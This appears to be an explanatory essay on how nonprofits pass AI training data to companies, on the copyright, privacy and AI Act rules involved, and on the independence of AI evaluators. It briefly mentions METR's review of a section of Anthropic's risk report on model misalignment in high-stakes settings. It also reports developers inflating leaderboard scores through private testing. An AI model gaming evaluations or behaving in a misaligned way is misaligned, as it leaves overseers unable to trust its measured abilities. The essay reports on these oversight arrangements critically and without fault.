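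Openness had also made the investigation possible. Google had trained its Imagen model partly on a LAION dataset and decided in 2022 not to release the model, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. OpenAI said it did not use LAION, but outsiders could not run Thiel's test on its private collection, so they had to rely on the company's account of what was in it.

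### Common Crawl and the publishers

LAION could not retrieve other people's copies. Common Crawl itself holds the copies that publishers want deleted, and it has kept most or all of them.

In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for. Many news sites send the whole article to the browser and then run code to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's software never runs that code, so it saves the full text, according to an account of the investigation by PPC Land, a marketing trade site. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that the crawler does not log in to sites, go behind paywalls or evade restrictions. Both descriptions can be accurate. The two sides disagree about whether a crawler should respect a paywall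 that hides an article only after the site has sent it.

More damaging, Reisner found that Common Crawl's archive still held large numbers of articles that publishers had asked it to remove, and the file records showed no changes to any content file since 2016. The New York Times had asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, that "approximately 50%" of its members' content had been removed. Other publishers were told 50%, then 70%, then 80%.

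Skrenta answered that nobody can edit the archive's files without breaking them. Common Crawl instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. This may be normal practice for archivists, but it isn't what the lawyer's letter described, and Skrenta did not explain where the percentages came from. Skrenta also did not dispute that the search tool shows "no captures" for sites whose articles are in the archive, but wrote that the tool was built for searching, not for confirming removals. At least one publisher had used it to check for removal and wrongly concluded that its articles were gone.

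The investigation also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, after 15 years in which Elbaz's family trust had been almost its only funder. Skrenta wrote that AI companies' gifts covered a small fraction of the charity's needs and that no donor controls what it collects, publishes or removes. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, then calculated from the charity's public tax returns that companies and funders close to the AI industry had provided over 60% of its donations in 2024 (PPC Land, 2026). Both claims about funding could be true if donations paid for only a small part of that year's costs. Neither shows that a donor influenced a decision, but the charity now takes money from companies that would lose data if it granted every removal request.

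Skrenta told Reisner that policing users was not Common Crawl's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." That comparison leaves out some of its work. Common Crawl's developers have co-written papers on preparing training data, and it hosts a dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia built from Common Crawl data. Baack had suggested requiring AI developers to say when they use the archive. This modest condition would have mattered, since at least 30 of the 47 language models that Baack reviewed had used Common Crawl. Skrenta had read the suggestion but did not plan to adopt it.

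In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance demanded that Common Crawl delete articles on request and ban the use of its archive for AI. It also pointed to Common Crawl's terms of use, which require AI developers to cover Common Crawl's costs if someone sues over their use of the data. The Alliance treats this as a tacit admission that such uses are unlawful. Clauses like this are common in software contracts, though, and show only that Common Crawl sees a legal risk and wants its users to bear it.

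A second trade group, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June. Its lawyers are considering a claim that Common Crawl misled publishers about removals, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). Such a claim would not depend on whether AI training infringes copyright. The letter also alleges that Common Crawl confirmed some removals and later said the cost of the technical work prevented them, which suggests that deletion is expensive but not impossible.

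Common Crawl has added hundreds of news sites to its public opt-out list and is helping to develop a standard way for sites to state their preferences. Both steps mainly affect future crawls. No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl by early December 2026. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and several regional papers have instead accused a company, the browser maker Brave, of being a "dealer" in scraped news.

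### When one company gets the data

A nonprofit can also share its data with only one company. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, did this with Paige.AI, a startup that launched in February 2018 with $25 million from investors. Paige got exclusive rights to use the hospital's archive of 25 million tissue slides, along with decades of its pathologists' work, to develop software that detects cancer.

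In September 2018 ProPublica and The New York Times revealed that the hospital held shares in Paige, as did a member of its executive board, the chair of its pathology department and the head of one of its laboratories. Three other board members had invested in the company. Pathologists at the hospital objected that a few colleagues had received shares in a business that depended on 60 years of work by the whole department. They also objected to a commercial venture using patients' slides, even anonymous ones, without the patients' knowledge.

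The pathology chair, David Klimstra, said he would give up his stake. In January 2019 the hospital barred its top executives from sitting on the boards of outside health companies, though it was also responding to a separate scandal over drug-company payments to its chief medical officer. Paige kept its access to the slides. The deal did produce a medical tool, prostate-cancer software that US regulators authorized in 2021. In 2025 the health-data company Tempus bought Paige for about $81 million and, again without the patients having a say, gained the use of a large collection of slides licensed from the hospital.

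Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people in distress by text message, had a similar arrangement with Loris.ai. Nancy Lublin, the charity's founder, set up Loris in 2018 to sell software that helps customer-service staff handle difficult conversations, and ran both organizations for a time. The charity owned part of Loris and expected a share of its revenue. In return, Loris could learn from the charity's conversations after staff had removed names and other identifying details.

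Politico reported Crisis Text Line's data-sharing arrangement with Loris on January 28, 2022. The charity pointed out that people who texted it had agreed to its terms of service. Critics, including a former volunteer, Tim Reierson, doubted that someone in a crisis could give meaningful consent by accepting a long legal document. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, called for the sharing to stop. Three days after the story, Crisis Text Line ended the agreement and asked Loris to delete the data. The researcher danah boyd, a board member who had voted for the arrangement, published an account calling it a mistake.

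The charity said that Loris had not accessed any of its data since early 2020. The decision therefore prevented future use, but Loris had already had time to learn from the conversations. As with LAION's pictures, deleting the data would not by itself remove what any software had learned from it.

### Open and exclusive transfer compared

| Power | Open release | Exclusive transfer |
|---|---|---|
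| Get information | Anyone can inspect the data, but users need not reveal themselves | The nonprofit knows the user and can require reports; outsiders may see neither the data nor the contract |
| Block a decision | The nonprofit, but only before release | The nonprofit, for as long as its contract allows |
| Remove decision-makers | No power over the companies that use the data | Votes in the company, if the nonprofit's shares carry them |
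| Win a remedy | Copyright owners can sue users they can identify; a permissive license gives the nonprofit little to enforce | The nonprofit can sue for breach of contract; regulators can challenge an unfair price |

An exclusive deal gives the nonprofit more control. Crisis Text Line could cut off its only commercial partner in three days, while LAION did not know who all its users were. But the nonprofit may not want to use that control, because an exclusive deal also lets it share in the profits. Memorial Sloan Kettering would have lowered the value of its own shares by ending Paige's exclusive access, and several of its board members would have lost money too.

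Open release creates less of this conflict because the nonprofit gets no shares. It also lets outsiders such as Thiel find faults that the nonprofit has missed. But released copies cannot be recalled, which is a serious drawback for a dataset that may contain illegal or private material, so such a dataset has to be checked before release.

Neither arrangement gives much power to the people in the data. Patients, texters and the children in the abuse images had no part in the decision to share the data, and most could not have known about it. In both exclusive deals, the nonprofits changed course only after reporters brought the terms to public attention.

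### Letting contributors set the terms

The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, is trying a different arrangement. In 2025 it opened the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities and organizations can share datasets while keeping ownership of them. They select the license, can decide who gets access, and may give the data away, charge for it or ask for something else in return. Since October 2025 Mozilla has distributed Common Voice, its large collection of volunteers' speech recordings, only through this platform.

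This addresses several of the failures at LAION and Common Crawl. Users who sign in and accept terms leave a record, so a contributor who discovers a problem can notify them. Keeping the license with the original copy also reduces the mislabeling that Longpre and colleagues found. If a company breaks a contributor's terms, the contributor may have a contract claim, which doesn't depend on how courts treat AI training under copyright law.

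The platform can't take back a file once someone has downloaded it, or easily detect that a company has secretly trained a model on it. It also works best for groups that can organize, such as speakers of a minority language who record themselves reading aloud. Someone whose photograph appears on another person's website has no dataset to upload, so they can't set terms for its use. A company that dislikes a community's conditions can still take whatever Common Crawl holds in the same language for free.

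## Does the nonprofit step let companies avoid rules that would bind them?

Andy Baio's complaint about data laundering is partly that companies let universities and nonprofits do copying that would be harder to defend legally if the companies did it themselves. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule while its commercial result stays the same. A nonprofit's involvement amounts to arbitrage only if the nonprofit gets a lighter rule than the company would, the company ends up with the same commercial result, and no equivalent duty takes effect when the company takes over the data or the model.

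Suppose a law lets universities copy any newspaper article but lets newspapers refuse companies. A company then downloads a university's collection. If the company must still respect the refusals, it has saved some work but is still bound by the rule. If it doesn't have to, the newspapers have lost a right only because the copying happened in two steps. Nobody has to prove that the company planned this, because the test is about effects, not intent. But even if the duty applies again to the company, it can achieve little if the people it protects cannot find out who broke it.

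### Two exceptions in EU copyright law

Software cannot analyze a picture without first copying it, and copying normally needs the owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive therefore contains two exceptions for text and data mining. It defines this as the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
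|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organizations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, but for online works only in machine-readable form |
| Can a contract forbid the copying? | No | Yes |
| How long may the copies last? | As long as research needs them, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |

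Both exceptions require lawful access to the work, and neither entitles the work's owner to payment. The main advantage of being a research organization is therefore the right to copy works even when their owners have refused permission.

To stop companies from using this advantage, the directive excludes an organization from Article 3 if a company has "decisive influence" over it and also gets preferential access to its results. The preamble describes this influence as control through structural ties, such as shares or membership, and it accepts partnerships between research bodies and business. An institute would therefore be disqualified if a carmaker controlled it and saw its findings six months before anyone else, but a university would not be disqualified just because a carmaker paid for its research and got the results when everyone else did.

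Open release weakens this safeguard because when anyone can download a dataset, no company has preferential access to it, even one that paid most of its cost.

### Kneschke v. LAION

In the leading case, Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued LAION for downloading a photograph in the second half of 2021 while it was building LAION-5B, its list of image links and captions. LAION had copied the watermarked preview from a photo agency's website so that its software could check the picture against the caption. The agency's terms banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like."

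In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim. Pesch (2025), a German law professor, published a translation of the judgment with a commentary. The court held that LAION had copied the photograph but that the German version of Article 3 allowed it. It reasoned that making a dataset can count as research, because research includes preparatory steps such as collecting data from which somebody may later learn something. It found LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away. The court considered LAION's organization and financing irrelevant to this question, along with companies' later use of the dataset.

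Kneschke argued that LAION was too close to business because one of its co-founders was head of machine learning operations at Stability AI and another member was a research scientist there. The court responded that these two jobs did not prove that Stability AI had decisive influence over LAION's research.

Kneschke also produced a 2021 chat in which a LAION co-founder allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. This came closer to the preferential access that the directive forbids. The court did not decide whether the company got early access, or whether a promise of it would be enough, because Kneschke had not shown decisive influence. LAION itself had said that a company supplied it with computing power in its start-up phase, but according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the court did not evaluate this.

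The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that neither donated computing power nor a minor payment of $5,000 for data access amounts to structural control over a research agenda, according to *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* by the law firm Bird & Bird. Some LAION members worked for Google and Stability AI, but this would matter only if they controlled the association on their employers' behalf.

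These holdings follow the directive's wording, but they make its safeguard hard to use. A small association that depends on one donor's computers may build what the donor wants without giving the donor a vote. The person objecting must also prove the company's influence, usually without access to the association's messages or accounts. Most photographers could probably find less evidence than Kneschke, who had a chat log and some job titles.

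### LAION did not need to be a nonprofit to win

The appeal court also held that the general exception in Article 4, which is open to companies, covered the download. This second ground weakens the charge of arbitrage, because it implies that Stability AI could lawfully have made the same copy itself for the same purpose. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) suggests that the court added this ground to make its judgment less vulnerable on appeal.

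The two Hamburg courts disagreed about the agency's ban on bots. The lower court leaned towards treating it as a valid opt-out, because AI systems can read ordinary language. It thought it would be contradictory to let developers use the exception to build models that understand text, but not expect them to use such models to read a refusal. LAION's own software could already compare a picture with a written description.

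The appeal court was not persuaded. heise online's *AI Training* quotes the court's reasoning that a program able to compare captions and images could not necessarily evaluate long terms of use. Kneschke had to show that machines could interpret the ban in 2021, and he had not. He argued that a programmer could easily have written a suitable tool at the time, but he raised this too late for the court to consider.

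The same words might be a valid opt-out today, since the court tied the standard to the technology available at the time of copying. If so, Article 3 is more valuable now than it was in 2021. Few websites then had an opt-out that a court was sure to accept, so companies had nearly as much freedom as research organizations. As more owners adopt machine-readable opt-outs, research organizations can still copy work that companies can't.

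Lawyers also disagree about what the ruling covers. Bird & Bird reads it as covering the training of generative AI. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, says the court expressly limited its reasoning to comparing pictures with captions before training. The narrower reading is better supported. In a press release reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the Federal Court of Justice says the appeal court treated later training as irrelevant to its decision.

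Kneschke then took the case to the Federal Court, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on September 3, 2026. His lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said that the court must refer any open questions of European law to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. A few days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges were poised to refer questions to that court. Their decision is due on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

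The EU court already has a related case, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. In an opinion on November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it reject the questions about training, partly because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Abogado General Szpunar*, 2026). He addressed training anyway but warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

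The Advocate General thinks Article 4 usually permits training on protected works, provided that the developer does not take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The court often follows such opinions but does not have to. If it follows this one, the nonprofit step would matter mainly for works whose owners have opted out, because companies could usually mine other works without a nonprofit's help.

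### What a company must do with the nonprofit's data or model

A company that trains on LAION-5B has to download the pictures itself, and Pesch's commentary treats this as an act of copying separate from LAION's. Because the company is not a research organization, it cannot use Article 3 and must rely on Article 4, which requires it to respect valid opt-outs. For link datasets, the nonprofit step therefore does not legally exempt the company from that duty.

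In practice the duty is hard to enforce. LAION's list does not record whether a picture's owner has objected, so a company would have to check billions of pages to comply. It could instead skip the checks and keep its training data secret in the hope that nobody finds out.

A company that downloads Common Crawl's archive makes a new copy, so it again needs its own exception. But a publisher's opt-out may be on a website the company never visits.

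The strongest case that the nonprofit step lets companies avoid rules involves finished models. Suppose a university uses Article 3 to train an image generator on pictures whose owners have opted out, and then publishes the weights. A company that builds a paid service on those weights does not copy the pictures, so the owners cannot enforce their opt-out against it under Article 4 unless the weights themselves contain copies.

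Courts disagree about whether a trained model can itself be a copy of the works used to train it. Pesch accepts that training is a form of data mining but argues that a model which memorizes a work goes beyond extracting information. In 2026 the Munich regional court took a similar view in the German music society GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. It held that Suno's model contained copies of the songs in the case and that offering the model in Germany infringed copyright (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). In November 2025, however, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

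On the Munich view, a company that offers the university's model in Germany would be liable for any works the model had memorized, but not for the much larger number from which it had only learned general patterns. On the London view, the company would not be liable for either. The owners' opt-outs would therefore have no effect on the paid service under the London view and only a limited effect under the Munich view, which is close to what the arbitrage test describes. This example is hypothetical, though. The Hamburg appeal court decided only that Article 3 covers making a dataset, and a court could still hold that it does not cover training a generative model for release to the public.

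### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no separate exception for research organizations. A court decides whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. The purpose factor includes whether the use is commercial or for nonprofit education, so nonprofit status helps but does not decide the case. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the fair use defense of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, even though it accepted that the library was not lending scanned books commercially.

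AI companies have tried to benefit from the noncommercial origin of their data. *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* (Moreno, 2024) reports that they argued in lawsuits and to the US Copyright Office that material nonprofits collect for research and give away is fair use. Lawyers Moreno interviewed were less sure. Meaghan Kent asked whether commercial use removes fair use protection, and if so, whether the nonprofit loses it or only the company. Evan Gourvitz thought that how the company uses the material matters more than whether it paid the nonprofit.

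An older case supports Gourvitz. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against Michigan Document Services, a copy shop that sold photocopied course readings to university students. The shop pointed to its customers' educational purpose, but the court assessed the shop's own copying, which was commercial. Under the same approach, an AI company could not rely on the educational purpose of the nonprofit that supplied its data.

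In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for example, three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over copies of their books. The company had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training the models on the authors' books and scanning the printed books were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

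One of the pirated collections, Books3, held nearly 200,000 books. EleutherAI, an informal group that later became a nonprofit, had included it in the Pile, a free training dataset. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021. Alsup judged the company's conduct by what it had copied and why. The fact that researchers could get Books3 for free did not excuse Anthropic.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. US law allows fixed damages of at least $750 per work for most infringements and up to $150,000 for deliberate ones, so the minimum for these books would have been about $360 million. The settlement covered two pirate libraries other than Books3. Alsup had declined to let authors sue as a group over Books3 because its records made its contents harder to identify. Poor documentation can therefore weaken a claim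 even against a company that is fully subject to the law.

Nonprofit status does bring one definite advantage. A court must waive fixed damages against a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution that reasonably believed its copying was fair use. A company that acquires the copies gets no such waiver, and trusting its supplier is no defense, because infringement does not require knowledge. Since the advantage stays with the nonprofit, the arrangement fails the arbitrage test. But *Bartz* is one trial judge's ruling followed by a settlement, so other courts may weigh the fair use factors differently.

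### Consumer protection and privacy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its governing statute covers corporations that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, so it excludes genuine charities. Nonprofit status alone does not exempt an organization. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the agency could act against the California Dental Association, a nonprofit that provided substantial economic benefits to its dentist members. The FTC can also pursue a sham charity that exists to enrich insiders.

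Collecting data through a nonprofit can weaken federal protection for the people who provide it. Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, let the software company Loris learn from its conversations with people in distress. If a genuine charity misleads people about how it will use their messages, the FTC generally cannot sue it. The agency can sue the company that receives the messages, but it has to show that the company itself deceived people or treated them unfairly. A company that made no promises to the texters and received messages without names may have done neither. State attorneys general can often still act against the charity.

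California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has a similar limit. It applies to for-profit businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million, trade in the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. It generally doesn't cover nonprofits, but it does cover an organization that controls or is controlled by a covered business if the two share branding and the business shares consumers' personal information with the organization. A charity that owns an AI company of the same name could therefore come under the law.

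A covered company that obtains personal data from a nonprofit has its own duties, such as telling people on request what data it holds about them. But the right to deletion covers only data the company collected from the consumer, so a person whose data came through a charity may be able to find out about it but not have it erased. Much AI training data falls outside the law no matter who collects it, because the statute excludes a broad range of publicly available information and data that no longer identifies anyone. Getting scraped web pages through a nonprofit therefore usually does little more to help a company avoid the rules.

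### The EU AI Act

The exemptions in the EU's AI Act that look useful to nonprofits do not depend on nonprofit status. The act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Companies' laboratories and charities' laboratories can both use these exemptions, and both lose them when they start to supply the model commercially.

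Releasing a model as open source brings a narrower exemption. A provider of a general-purpose model must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. It is exempt from this duty if it publishes the weights and other key information under a free license, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. The provider must still have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of its training content. These two duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They partly fix the weakness in the directive, because a seller must explain how it handles opt-outs even if a nonprofit assembled its data.

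The summary reveals less about data that came through a nonprofit. In the Commission's template, a company that scraped the web lists the main domains it took content from, but a company that used a public dataset may only have to name the dataset. A publisher could then learn that a model used Common Crawl but not whether its own articles were in the portion the company selected. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data, whether they are nonprofits or companies and whether their services are free or paid.

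A larger gap affects companies that adapt someone else's open model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, such a company generally becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. If a nonprofit used 900 units of computing to train a model, a company could use up to 300 units adapting it for sale without taking on a provider's duties for the model. The nonprofit would still need the copyright policy and training summary if it had placed the model on the EU market. The company would have to meet the act's requirements for its finished product, which can be extensive for a medical or hiring tool. But the same threshold applies when the original developer is a company, so the advantage comes from using an existing model, not from the nonprofit's legal form.

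| Rule | Lighter treatment | Does the duty revive downstream? |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright directive | Research organizations may ignore opt-outs | Yes, when the company makes its own copies; doubtful when it only takes over a trained model |
| US copyright law | A nonprofit purpose favors fair use; some institutions can avoid fixed damages | Yes; courts judge the company's own copying |
| FTC rules on unfair and deceptive practices | Genuine charities are generally exempt | Partly; the company answers only for its own conduct |
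| California Consumer Privacy Act | Nonprofits are generally exempt | Partly; the right to deletion does not cover data obtained from a third party |
| EU AI Act, research | Models solely for research are exempt, whoever makes them | Yes, when a provider places the model on the market |
| EU AI Act, open source | Less documentation for open models, whoever makes them | Yes for a company that becomes the model's provider; usually not for one that makes only modest changes |

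## What happens to outside scrutiny when nonprofit staff and projects turn commercial?

Many of AI companies' duties only work if somebody outside the company can detect a breach. Thiel found the abuse images in LAION-5B while working at a university, and Baack studied Common Crawl for a foundation. A company can hire such researchers, pay their organizations, or give them access on its own terms. Each of these may make its products safer, but also leaves fewer qualified people free to criticize it.

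### Where AI researchers go

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* puts the share in the United States and Canada at 70.7% for 2022, with 20% going to academia. In 2011 the two shares were about equal. Few people return to academia from industry, and their share of new AI faculty fell from 13% in 2019 to 7% in 2022. These figures cover new PhDs and new faculty, so they do not measure how many people leave nonprofits such as Ai2.

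When a professor leaves a university, students miss some of what that person would have taught. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that students founded fewer AI startups after AI professors left their universities for industry. The effect on scrutiny is harder to measure because there is no record of investigations that did not happen.

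A researcher who hopes to work for a company also has a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence comes from finance. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before moving, but did not inflate the ratings of other companies. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases. Lawyers can impress future employers by winning. An AI evaluator who wants a job at the company under evaluation is closer to the credit analyst, whose future employer gains directly from a lenient rating.

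Some people who join a company cannot speak freely even after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former staff from the promise.

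Researchers inside a company can change how it trains a model, while outsiders can often test only the finished product. Evaluators also need people who know how the companies work. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models.

### Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures progress in AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly secret mathematics problems. The best models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

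Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called this lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. To check that it complied, Epoch was withholding the solutions to 50 problems.

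The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the problem set. But the mathematicians could not consider OpenAI's role before contributing, because the contract kept that role secret.

Also in April, Besiroglu and two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Mechanize builds simulated work tasks on which AI companies can train their models. It described its potential market as the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. Its backers included Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe. Critics objected that donors worried about AI risk had paid for expertise that would now speed up automation. The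 founders answered that automation would make people much richer.

Epoch's published data remained free to use. Starting a company also does not show that the three had slanted their earlier research. But a nonprofit that forecasts AI's economic effects can reasonably ask staff to disclose any plans for a business that depends on those effects.

### LMArena and the companies it ranks

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking, which AI companies use in their advertising. The team formed a company in April 2025. A month later it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. The university's investment arm was one of the lead investors. In January 2026 the company raised another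 $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues published an audit of the ranking, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, just as the project was becoming a company. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Companies can use this data to train their models to win votes.

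Private testing can raise a score even when none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose 27 equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this error, but a company that has learned which style of answer voters like would keep that advantage.

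LMArena replied that it had publicly described its testing policy, that any developer could submit models, and that choosing the version people prefer is a legitimate use of testing. It also disputed some of the figures, including the share of open models. Several of the auditors worked at Cohere, whose own models appeared in the ranking, so they had an interest too. LMArena accepted part of the criticism in a related case. In April 2025, Meta had reached second place with a version of Llama 4 adapted for conversation that differed from the one it released. LMArena said this was not what it expected from developers and tightened its rules.

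Nearly all the data in the audit came from before the project became a company, so pursuing profit for investors cannot explain the unequal access. Incorporation created a different problem, because LMArena now has paying customers among the companies it ranks. It began selling evaluations in September 2025, and within about four months its annualized revenue reached roughly $30 million. A university project could also favor the developers that supplied its models, but it had less money to lose by offending them.

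### What Ai2 lost

Besides Xnor.ai, Ai2's successful startups include Lexion, a contract-software company that DocuSign bought for $165 million in 2024. These companies took promising products out of the institute but left its main research program in place.

The departures of 2026 affected scrutiny more directly. In 2025 Ai2 contributed to *The Leaderboard Illusion* and released a tool that matches an OLMo model's answers to passages in its training data, so outsiders can check whether the model has copied something. They can't do this with most other large language models, because the makers keep the data secret. When the core of the OLMo group moved to Microsoft, Ai2 lost much of the experience needed to build new models that outsiders can check this way. Microsoft could preserve some of the benefit by letting its recruits publish training data.

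### Who the evaluators are, and who pays them

Safety evaluators face a more direct conflict of interest than academic researchers, because they need access from the companies they judge. They also have different legal forms.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Money and other support |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Charity | Donations; free model use from AI companies |
| Transluce | Charity | No fee for its OpenAI assessment; OpenAI covers the computing |
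| Apollo Research | PBC since 2026, previously a project of a charity | Grants in its charity years; now develops commercial safety products |
| Goodfire | PBC | Venture capital, including from Anthropic |
| Accenture | Listed company | Fees from clients, including Anthropic for this work |

METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic but used free tokens (units of model use), mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic does pay the consultancy Accenture. When it announced this in September 2026, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

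An evaluator's charitable status doesn't establish that it is independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. These ties don't prove that METR has softened a finding. Gyges's stronger point is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR needs Anthropic's consent to get access, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right of access.

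Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has a different conflict. It is assessing OpenAI, whose rival Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake might give Anthropic no influence, but readers of Goodfire's findings would want to know how large the stake is.

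### What the evaluators may see and publish

Until autumn 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on terms that strongly favored the company. For a review published on October 20, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But the review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal report.

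In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its results. The company also said that, to count as independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
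|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for a team of six | A separate scope for each assessor; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
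| Openness about limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce and Apollo may explain the limits on their work |

METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers.

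Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to judge an agreement. Anthropic had more power over the October review but removed nothing, probably because METR had seen much less. The November report contained more that was worth hiding, and readers have to take more of it on trust.

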